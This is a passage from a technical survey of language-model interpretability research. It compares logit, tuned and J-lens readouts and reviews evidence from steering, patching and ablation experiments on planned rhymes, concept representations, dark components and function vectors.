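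This is a single example, and the word that changed comes immediately before the rhyme. The swap also applied at every position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". The example shows that a planned word can affect the choice just before it, but not that a plan for "fight" at the start of the line influenced "Prepared to face".

The vector for "light" might also promote "morning" directly, because the two words often occur together, much as the vector for "spider" might contain some of "8". Hanna and Ameisen tested for such a shortcut in sentences like the one about the accountant. In Qwen-3 models, they found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely in examples where the model had wrongly given "a" a higher probability. When they froze all other features, so that only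 the direct effect remained, the edit helped far less and hurt about as often. Most of the effect therefore passed through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The couplet swap alone doesn't show whether the vector for "light" promotes "morning" directly or through other features.

In these experiments, the plans are words that the model will write later. Vocabulary readouts are well suited to finding such plans, especially the J-lens, which includes effects on later outputs. If the model had planned only the sound of the rhyme, or only that the line should have eight words, no single token would describe the plan.

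### Evidence from 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for planned rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "pain". For each family, they averaged the residual stream at the end of 85 first lines. To steer a model from the "sick" family to the "pain" family, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at one token and one layer.

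In nearly all the models, the second line then rhymed with the new family about as often as it had with the original one. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "light".

To test whether the second line's earlier words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. After "bathed in a golden", for example, "light" is a likely guess even with no line to rhyme with. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Topic could explain some of this, because a couplet that begins with the night may well go on to mention light. But the results were similar for steered lines,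 whose first lines kept their original topic and rhyme.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. This conclusion depends on what their steering changes. Steering at the last word of the first line works in all the models, typically in the lower layers, where the vector probably represents little more than the word itself. Steering "brick" towards words that rhyme with "pain" may therefore be similar to replacing it with a word like "rain". The model could then attend to this word when it produces the rhyme, without having prepared anything at the line break.

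### Where the rhyme information is used

Ma and Rui tested the last word and the line break separately. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched the vector from one line into the other. These are the shares of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at once, from 100 samples per entry:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
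|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time shows the information moving from the last word to the line break. The last word matters in the early layers, but its influence drops sharply around layer 30 of 62, as the line break's influence rises. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information. Changing only what these heads bring from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for replacing the entire vector at the best layer. These percentages are rough because there were only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is too large for that to matter.

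Probes can also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In those models, attention may have copied information about the rhyming word to the line break without any later computation using it. A researcher with only the probe results would have concluded that all three large models had a plan at the line break.

Gemma-3-27B isn't the only model that can be steered at the line break, since Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B there. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their results don't show whether the other models prepare for the rhyme in the words before it. A model that keeps attending to "fright" could still choose those words to lead up to a rhyme with it. Whether this counts as planning is partly a matter of definition, but in that case there would be no separate plan at the line break for a lens to find.

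### Models that rhyme without preparing

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets written by Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would change them.

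The researchers then removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines, and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so steering had changed the earlier words without making the new rhyme more likely to follow. In experiments of this kind, an edit can therefore change the words before a rhyme without showing that the model prepared for it.

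The result seems to conflict with that of Maar and colleagues, who included Qwen3 models, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose its last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the context. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the context could help. Both results would fit if Qwen3 models prepare slightly for the rhyme.

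Only a small minority of Qwen-3's couplets contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model writes "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of children's stories, at most about 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained the word in a context adapted to it.

The choice between "a" and "an" shows how planning depends on model size. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always write "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually gets both articles right. On a similar task, small models give the right number of remaining animals but write "there are 1 dog", so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain their errors. Even the larger models are unreliable in Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", and few planning features are active on that task.

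Nainani and colleagues found no planning when they gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no group of SAE features passed their test for planning. A group passes if its features have a later word among their top logit-lens tokens, and if subtracting them removes that word, changes the next token, and changes at least one token in between. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the researchers call this improvisation.

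The test requires a match in the logit lens, so it can find only plans that are words. Gemma-2-2B also had features for sounds such as "et" in its circuit for "habit", but the test can't count a sound as a plan. The negative result is therefore good evidence that the model hadn't chosen "habit" early, but weaker evidence that it hadn't prepared for the rhyme at all.

On programming problems, the same model sometimes passed the test and sometimes didn't, even for successive tokens of one solution. In one case, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" were active before it wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Without them, it closed the bracket and left out the rule.

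Another example is less convincing. The model writes a formula for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues trace its plan for the "2" in "$n+2$" back to the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. If "find" comes before the name of the number, as is likely in such an instruction, the vector at "find" can't contain information about which formula the model will need. Subtracting a feature there may change the program for some other reason.

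### Length, content and the number of steps

A response also has properties that concern the whole text, such as its length. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six of these from the prompt's activations, before the model had written anything. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and compared the predictions with the models' actual responses.

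| Property of the response | Baseline for the probe |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | No correlation, and the model's own estimate |
| Number of steps in a maths solution | No correlation |
| Which of four animals appears in a story | Chance, 25% |
| Which of five options the model picks after explaining | Chance, 20% |
| Whether a multiple-choice answer is correct | Chance, 50% |
| Whether the model's stance on a claim matches the facts | Chance, 50% |

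The probes beat the baselines on all six. The correlations for length and number of steps were strong in instruction-tuned models and weaker in base models. Base models could barely estimate the length of their own responses, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes also worked on prompts from a different dataset for the same task, though less accurately.

These baselines don't show how much of each property one could predict from the prompt alone. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about the capital of France, and a hard maths problem usually needs more steps than an easy one. A probe could learn to recognize such questions even if the model had no plan for its response. The model always chose its most likely token in these experiments, so the prompt determined the response. As with the line count, a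 powerful enough decoder could work out every property from the prompt's tokens. A fairer baseline would be a predictor as flexible as the probe, but given only the words of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses what their probes find. Hanna and Ameisen checked this for the animal in the story. They reproduced the probe result, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B in almost all layers. They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

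The model could still have planned the animal at earlier tokens of the prompt, which this patch leaves unchanged. But the information the probe read at the last token had little influence on the story. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the sentences before the animal rarely hint at it. A "small, curious" creature could be almost any animal, so the model has little need to plan. Neither paper includes a comparable test for length or number of steps.

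### Plans that have no word

The couplets are better evidence for plans without words. The Qwen-3 features for the original and new rhymes respond to fragments with a particular vowel or final consonant. The model may have one feature for the vowel in "stayed", another for its final "d", and none for any specific word. A lens might still list several words that rhyme with "stayed", and a reader could guess the sound from them.

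Other features respond two to four tokens before a line ends. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied them by five early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they reversed the features' sign, fewer than 20% of couplets that had previously rhymed still did. The features seem to make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Multiplying by five is a large edit, and it sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". It is unclear whether the features represent an end that the model has planned or how much of the line it has written. But like the count of remaining characters in line wrapping, they represent something about the structure ahead that affects the output. Hanna and Ameisen identified them from the texts that activate them.

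Vocabulary readouts can show a model's progress or strategy even when the model doesn't write it out, as long as an ordinary word describes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "halfway" and "done" appear in the J-lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, although neither word is in the prompt or the output. This example includes no intervention on those words. In another experiment, the model had to either repeat its previous choice between A and B or switch. The lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging them reversed the choice.

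Token readouts have shown plans for rhymes and single later words, and interventions have confirmed them, at least in some models and over short distances. These experiments haven't shown that token readouts can reveal a planned length or number of steps. Probes for those properties don't yet establish that models plan them, so we can't conclude that the readouts are missing a plan.

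## Interventions that separate the vocabulary part from the rest

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave, and swapping "fight" for "light" changed how it ended a couplet. Both edits used J-lens vectors, so they show that changing word directions can change a model's output. But those directions make up only a small part of a concept's representation, and changing the rest might have worked just as well. To test this, researchers have to change each part separately.

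### Splitting a concept vector in two

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts with a task in which researchers ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one example, the J-lens shows "Soccer" just before the model gives that answer. When the researchers swap the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every position, the model answers "Rugby".

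They then repeat the swap with concept vectors, the averages from prompts that begin with "Tell me about". They split each vector $c$ into two perpendicular parts,

$$c = c_J + c_R,$$

where $c_J$ is the J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and $c_R$ is the remainder, which has over 90% of the variance. In one condition they exchange only the J-space components of the two items, and in another only the remainders. They rescale every change to the same magnitude. A swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's five most likely outputs.

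A second experiment does the same for two-hop questions, using the probes for bridge entities and 25 J-lens vectors per probe. In one prompt, the researchers replace the unstated bridge entity, China, with France. A swap counts as successful here only if the answer for the new entity ranks first.

| Part swapped | Naming task | Two-hop questions (90 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
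| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The 59% and 5% naming results compare the effects of the two parts after rescaling to the same length, not at their original lengths in the concept vector. A J-space component with 6.5% of the vector's squared length is about a quarter as long as the vector, while the remainder is nearly as long as the whole. Rescaling therefore makes the J-space component almost four times as large relative to the remainder as it was originally.

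Another experiment makes it less likely that the remainder fails only because it is too small. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model named lightning as the thought but didn't write the word earlier in its reply. They then tried each part of the concept vectors at a range of strengths and compared the best results. The J-space component produced correct reports nearly as often as the raw J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

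However, naming a sport favours the J-space component, because the task measures whether a particular token has become more likely, which is the effect that defines a J-lens vector. The remainder could hold all the model's information about the rules of rugby and still score zero if it didn't make the model more likely to say "rugby".

The two-hop questions are a fairer test because the swapped entity isn't the answer. But a component built from 25 tokens could still include some that are close to the answer, such as "Paris" in the component for France. The earlier evidence that bridge swaps take effect before answer swaps came from single J-lens vectors, so it doesn't rule this out for the larger components. Because every answer is a word that the model has to produce, these tests also can't detect a part of the vector that the model uses only to choose a verb ending or the length of a line.

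### A remainder that works through the J-space

Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of the two-hop prompts (about 25 of 90). To see how, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues clamped the J-space. They recorded the concept's J-lens coordinates in an unmodified run, then held them at those values at every position and layer while swapping the remainder. This prevented later layers from using the new remainder to write the new entity into the J-space, and the success rate fell to 6%.

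The researchers conclude that the J-space component mediates the model's internal reasoning. The clamp supports this, but the remainder also matters. Without the clamp, later layers read the changed remainder and rewrote the J-space to match it, so the remainder indirectly caused the new answers. Similarly, in an ordinary run, early layers may identify the bridge in a form that no lens reads, and later layers may turn it into a word.

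The clamp keeps the new entity out of the J-space and also preserves the original one. If the unmodified run strongly represented China, the clamp holds that representation in place at every layer, even though the remainder now indicates France. The 6% result shows that the remainder rarely determines the answer when the two conflict. To test whether the remainder could produce the answer by itself, one could instead set the coordinates for both countries to an average value, so that the J-space favours neither.

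### Pathways that a swap can activate

Changing one part of a vector can also have an effect that the whole vector never has. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* for subspace activation patching, which copies only some directions of an activation from one run into another. They call it an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a worked example and two language-model tasks, including factual recall.

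The illusion needs two perpendicular directions. The first, $d$, changes with the concept, but nothing downstream reads it. The second, $m$, strongly affects the output but stays the same when the concept changes. In the coordinates $(d, m)$, changing the concept moves the activation by $(1, 0)$. Now split this change along the diagonal between the two directions:

$$(1, 0) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right).$$

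The amounts of $m$ in the two parts cancel, so the full change doesn't affect the output. But if a researcher patches in only the first part, it adds half a unit of $m$ and the output changes. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the concept, when the patch has activated a pathway that the concept doesn't normally use.

A split into a J-space component and a remainder could go wrong in the same way, but there are two reasons to doubt that this explains the results. First, the two parts push the output in opposite directions in the example, but on the two-hop questions both pushed the model towards the new answer more often than expected by chance. Second, if $d$ has no effect in any text, then $J_\ell d = 0$, so every J-lens vector is perpendicular to $d$ and no combination of them has a component along it.

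J-lens vectors can still combine directions that matter in different kinds of text. For example, a swap in a question about spiders might activate a pathway that the model uses only in stories about spiders. Using the average Jacobian reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their patches. They don't dispute the arithmetic above, but they disagree about when a distributed representation should count as a real mechanism, which a successful patch doesn't settle.

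### Using a language without its name

A better comparison would include tasks that need a piece of information but don't ask for its name. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues make this comparison using eight short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. They ask the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages. For each task, they swap the J-lens vector for the passage's language with another at the question's tokens.

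When an intervention swaps "Spanish" for "French" in the residual stream on a Spanish passage, the model identifies the language as French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changes from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it continues the passage in fluent Spanish and still detects when a French sentence interrupts the Spanish.

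"Spanish" appears in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a readout alone would not show that the word matters in two of them and hardly at all in the other two. In the line-wrapping experiment, by contrast, no numerals were visible in the lens, and swapping numerals left the line breaks unchanged.

The unchanged continuation doesn't show which part of the activations the model used instead. The swap applied to the question, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words in the passage. A more complete experiment would also exchange the remainders of the two languages, in the passage and in the question. If the model then continued in French but still identified the passage as Spanish, the two parts would have clearly separate roles.

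### Removing the strongest word directions

A broader test removes the most active words without choosing a concept in advance. At every token position in a band of layers, the researchers find the ten most active J-lens vectors and project them out of the residual stream. They exclude vectors for tokens among the ten most likely outputs of an ordinary run, so that the ablation doesn't simply block the words the model is about to write. Light, medium and heavy ablation differ in how many layers they cover.

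Heavy ablation reduces Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to almost zero. Its predictions for ordinary documents change much less at most positions. Where they do change, the model often seems to have lost a conclusion about the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Its text is still fluent but more generic.

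The same ablation on fourteen tasks gives this picture:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), odd-one-out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging grammaticality (CoLA) |
| Scores well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, translation, summarization, trivia questions (TriviaQA), Caesar ciphers, sonnets |
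| Depends on the format | School maths problems (GSM8K), which suffer much less when the model writes out its steps than when it answers directly |

The maths result is perhaps the most informative, because the problems are the same in both formats. If the model writes out "21", later positions can read it from the text, so the model no longer needs to hold it internally. We would expect this if the J-space holds intermediate results.

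The remaining tests support the claim that much of the model's flexible reasoning depends on the vocabulary part, though much of its processing does not. Both can be true because a single answer involves many computations. To answer the question about the spider, the model has to parse the sentence, identify the animal and recall a number. The ablation could disrupt the identification but leave the parsing intact, which would explain why the output remains fluent.

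It is less clear that the intervention separates automatic from flexible processing. TriviaQA tests factual recall and MMLU includes questions that require several steps, yet of the two, only the TriviaQA scores collapse. Most of the tasks that survive offer the answer in the prompt or require one of a few labels, while most of those that fail require the model to produce the content itself. The rule that protects likely outputs may widen this gap, since the letters of a multiple-choice question will usually be among the model's ten most likely tokens when it answers.

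Errors could also accumulate over a long answer such as a sonnet or a translation, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the written-out maths solutions are also long and hold up fairly well.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic" in a language model. Automatic tasks would then not need the J-space by definition. That they don't need it is an empirical claim about models only if researchers classify the tasks before running the ablation.

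A task that survives the ablation may still use the J-space, because about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance and the ablation removes only ten. The experiment does show that some tasks depend on the strongest word directions far more than others.

In another ablation, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. The rate at which the model reported a planted thought fell from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. In ordinary text, the model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These results support the same separation without direct edits to any word direction.

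### Dark components and the use of context

Kuleshova and colleagues report that disturbing what lies outside the vocabulary directions can change which source of information a model follows, which suggests that not everything there is routine bookkeeping. They used questions with a passage that contradicts what the model has learned. In one passage, the actor who played Crocodile Dundee is "Gyanendra of Nepal", whereas the model's own answer would be Paul Hogan. They measured the share of questions for which the model gives the passage's answer a higher average probability per token than the alternative.

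The intervention shuffles the dark components among the positions of a text, in four consecutive layers. If $\pi$ is a random reordering of the positions, the new vector at position $t$ is

$$\hat h_t = \|h_t\|\,\frac{h_{t,\perp} + h_{\pi(t),\text{d}}}{\|h_{t,\perp} + h_{\pi(t),\text{d}}\|}.$$

The intervention replaces the dark part of the residual vector at every position except the first with the dark part from another position, while keeping the visible part and the vector's overall length the same. Leaving the first token unchanged rules out effects from disrupting the dark space's known role in giving attention heads a harmless place to attend.

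As a control, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled components along directions from the middle of $W_U$'s range of singular values, using as many as it took to do the same damage to predictions on ordinary text. In Qwen3-8B at layers 20–23, this took 2,648 of the 4,096 directions, compared with 205 for the dark space. These are the results at those layers:

| Model | Questions | No change | Dark shuffled | Control |
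|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Facts about cities | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts about cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For questions about facts, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, the models were given no passage, and the score is the share of questions on which they preferred the true answer. Facts about sports and celebrities gave much the same pattern.

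In Qwen3-8B, the dark components matter a great deal for following the passage but very little for recalling facts. The effect grows steadily as more dark directions are shuffled. Shuffling 32 at these layers lowers the NQ-Swap score to 0.76, and shuffling 128 lowers it to 0.37. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect is smaller at these layers, but at layers 16–19 the score falls to 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the control.

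In the shuffled model, the remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible name become more likely by almost the same amount, so the model isn't switching to its own memory in particular. It seems to lose the information from the passage and favor any answer that sounds plausible.

The two kinds of questions differ in length and format as well as in the source of the answer. The factual ones are short yes-or-no questions, so there are fewer positions to shuffle and nothing to retrieve from far back in the text. Shuffling also scrambles any record of position in the dark components, which alone could disrupt retrieval from a long passage.

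A copying experiment controls for position. The model receives 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, and it can normally predict the second copy from the first. This time Kuleshova and colleagues exchanged dark components between sequences at the same position, so any purely positional information stayed correct. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero across a wide range of layers, while the control left it largely intact. The dark components must therefore carry sequence-specific information that the model needs for copying.

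Another test changes the size of the dark part relative to the rest. Enlarging it made both models follow the passage more often than usual, and shrinking it made them follow the passage less often. In Llama-3.1-8B, large increases removed the benefit. General damage is unlikely to explain an improvement over the unmodified model, so this result strengthens the case that the dark components take part in using the context.

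The researchers don't know the mechanism. They suggest dark directions may steer attention heads, which would fit the idea that such signals need not favour any token.

The results are evidence against the view that only the vocabulary part is important. They conflict less with the ablation battery than they seem to, because Sonnet 4.5 could still find answers in a passage without its strongest J-lens vectors. Retrieving a phrase from the context may therefore be one of the things that models do outside the J-space. This retrieval is still important, because it can determine whether an answer is based on the user's document or on a plausible guess.

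### Why the dark part isn't the J-space remainder

To compare the studies more closely, we would need to know how much the two "outside" parts overlap. The dark space depends only on $W_U$, but the J-space remainder changes with the vector, the layer and the number of tokens allowed. The remainder can include parts that aren't dark, because they strongly promote a token that the limit on the number of tokens kept out of the fit.

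A vector can also lie in the dark space and still have a large J-space component. In the example with the tokens "east", "west", "north" and "south", suppose a later block adds the dark third coordinate to the first. The J-lens vector for "east" then changes from $(1, 0, 0.01)$ to $(1, 0, 1.01)$. That vector alone accounts for about half of the squared length of the activation $(0, 0, 5)$, which is entirely dark.

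When Kuleshova and colleagues shuffle the dark components in the middle layers, they may also be changing the J-space. Repeating the shuffle with the J-lens coordinates clamped would show whether the model can lose track of a passage while its J-space stays the same.

### Vectors that steer but don't spell out an answer

Some vectors, called function vectors, represent an operation, such as "give the capital", rather than a concept. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computes them by averaging the final-token activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding a function vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. The study covers twelve tasks, each with eight prompt phrasings, in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

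For each task and model, Nadaf compares two scores. The first is how often the steered model gives the right answer at the best layer and steering strength. The second is how often the logit lens, applied at the best layer without steering, ranks the first token of the right answer in its top ten. A score above 10% counts as a success.

Steering and the lens both succeed in 58 of the 72 combinations. Steering alone succeeds in ten, and the lens alone in three. (Another part of the paper gives fourteen instead of ten.) The most striking cases are finding a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where steering scores 96% and the lens 4.7%, and naming capitals in the base Llama model, where steering scores 88% and the lens 5.6%. Elsewhere the paper gives 66.5% as the steering accuracy for capitals.

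These gaps are probably less meaningful than they look. The lens reads the model before steering, when it may not be working on the task at all. The two are also scored differently. Steering counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in the first few tokens, but the lens has to show the answer's first token immediately.

The figure for capitals is suspiciously low. It comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens essentially gives the model's own output. It would be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter model, given prompts like "The capital of France is", so rarely had the right city among its ten most likely tokens. The check may have looked for the wrong version of the token, such as one without the leading space.

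Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. For capitals in the same model, the right token reached the top ten at most 7.8% of the time in any layer. If that includes the last layer too, then either the model, which usually answers correctly, starts its answer with some other token, or the check misses the right token.

Two more decoders were meant to rule out a weakness of the logit lens. The first, a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, closed only one of the fourteen gaps, but it can't rotate a vector, so it would miss most differences in coordinates between layers. The second, a small neural network trained to predict the answers and compared with a control network trained on shuffled answers, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

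Three of the five remaining cases involve the colours of objects. Ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours, and the control did at least as well as the real probe, so the test can't show whether the answer was present in those three cases. That leaves only two of the original ten cases in which a more powerful decoder had a reasonable chance of finding the answer but didn't find it.

The readout of the function vectors themselves is better evidence. Even for tasks with over 90% steering accuracy, the vectors' top tokens include fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens are correct answers to any item in the task.

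We should expect this of an operation, because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan and so can't consistently favour either. A token that named the operation, such as "capital", wouldn't count as a right answer in this measure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mention earlier work in which function vectors were interpretable as tokens, so the incoherent readouts may not be universal. According to Nadaf, however, the study that introduced the term "function vector" found that the decoded tokens were not enough to build a working one, so the part with no clear translation into words seems to be necessary.

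The vector's effect on later layers differs between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the function vector for colours raised the lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%, so an unreadable instruction led to a readable answer in later layers. In the Llama and Gemma models, the readout barely changed when steering had worked but the lens had failed. Nadaf suggests that the vectors may act in these models by redirecting attention or changing which MLP neurons activate, but the doubts about the token check make this hard to judge.

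All these readouts use $W_U$, so they don't show how much of a function vector lies in the J-space. Splitting the vector into a J-space part and a remainder, as was done for concept vectors, would measure this directly. If the remainder of the vector for "give the capital" still produced Paris and Tokyo with the J-space clamped, that would be a clear case of flexible behaviour that doesn't pass through the vocabulary part.

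## What different readouts recover from the same activations

When one readout doesn't show a word, another projection of the same vector still might. Researchers can measure how often this happens by applying several readouts to the same activations and counting what each one recovers.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts. On each prompt, the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that is neither in the text nor the next output. Each concept is a single token. The researchers apply each lens to the vector at one chosen position and count the concept as found at $k$ if it ranks among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combine the results for many values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first.

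The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and for passages that evoke a concept without naming it. The lead was much larger for multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on the evocative passages and couplets.

To complete one of the two-hop prompts, the model must name the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards. All three lenses are applied to the same activations, but a researcher who looked only at the tuned lens's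 top token would conclude that the model had skipped the bridge entity, Mars.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output. Using "Mars" to predict the colour lowers its training loss, but ranking "Mars" highly doesn't, because "Mars" isn't the next word.

An affine map can make such a guess by adding scores. Suppose the vector at some layer contains one direction for "the answer is a colour" and another for "Mars". With invented scores, the lens might learn to add 3 to every colour word when the colour direction is present, and 2 each to "red", "planet" and "orbit" when the Mars direction is present. "Red" then scores 5, other colours 3, and "planet" and "orbit" 2, so "red" comes first even if the model hasn't yet retrieved the colour of Mars. Seeing "red" at 38% is therefore poor evidence that the model has retrieved the answer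 by that layer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give much the same explanation. They think the lens infers from early signals what kind of token the answer will be and then reports the most likely token of that kind. Intermediates such as "Mars", "big" in a multilingual prompt and "nine" in an arithmetic one do appear in its output at some layers, but they rank below likely outputs. The same explanation accounts for why the tuned lens did so badly on couplets and evocative passages. The researchers read these at a line break or a full stop, where an accurate prediction of the next token has little to do with the concept.

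In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens barely uses the activation. Its vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, so the learned matrix changes the activation very little. Without the learned constant $b_\ell$, the two lenses produce nearly identical outputs. The tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens at these depths because it adds this constant to every activation, which presumably favours common tokens.

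The best lens depends on the purpose. The tuned lens agrees most closely with the model's final output at every depth, and the J-lens agrees least, falling below even the logit lens through most of the network. But on two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models tested. The J-lens is therefore better at finding directions that the model uses, as well as at producing sensible words.

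### The choice of target layer

The J-lens doesn't always improve on the logit lens. Brauer and colleagues compared the two on DeepSeek V3, using 244 questions that the model answered correctly after ten dots of filler. Each question asks for the sum of two atomic numbers. A lens succeeded if it ranked the right number above all other integers. These are the results at the best combination of layer and position:

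| Hidden value | Layer | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second atomic number | 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

Both lenses also did best at the same positions. The model's output comes from layer 60, so all three readings are from the last fifth of the network. The lenses become more alike towards the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5 too, so the near tie doesn't rule out an advantage for the J-lens in earlier layers.

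Brauer and colleagues ranked only integers because their J-lens took derivatives of the final layer. They cite an earlier post by Brauer, *J-lens shouldn't target the final layer by default* (2026), which reports that such a lens raises all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of DeepSeek V3. If every number gains 4 units, "77" could climb from rank 3,000 to rank 50 in the whole vocabulary even if the vector contains nothing about 77, and a researcher might mistake this for a discovery. Ranking the integers against each other avoids the problem because a shared increase doesn't change their order.

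The target layer can be any layer from the one being read to the last. If it is the layer being read, a small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ changes only that position, and by the same amount, so the Jacobian is the identity, up to a constant that normalization removes, and the result is the logit lens. A later target includes more of what the model does with a direction, but also more of the final preparation for the next token. An earlier target leaves out that preparation, but requires assuming that $W_U$ can already read the target layer's coordinates.

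In Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving the target back one layer makes little difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the last block mostly calibrates the next-token prediction and contains less meaning. Leaving that block out and averaging with the mean instead of the median made the lens slightly better at finding intermediates. The amount of text also matters little, since a J-lens built from only ten prompts did better than the other two lenses. The shared increase for numbers in DeepSeek V3 suggests that the choice of target can matter more in some models than in others.

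### Reading the early layers

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens output is mostly noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain such content in a form the lens can't read. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives evidence for the second explanation in several open models.

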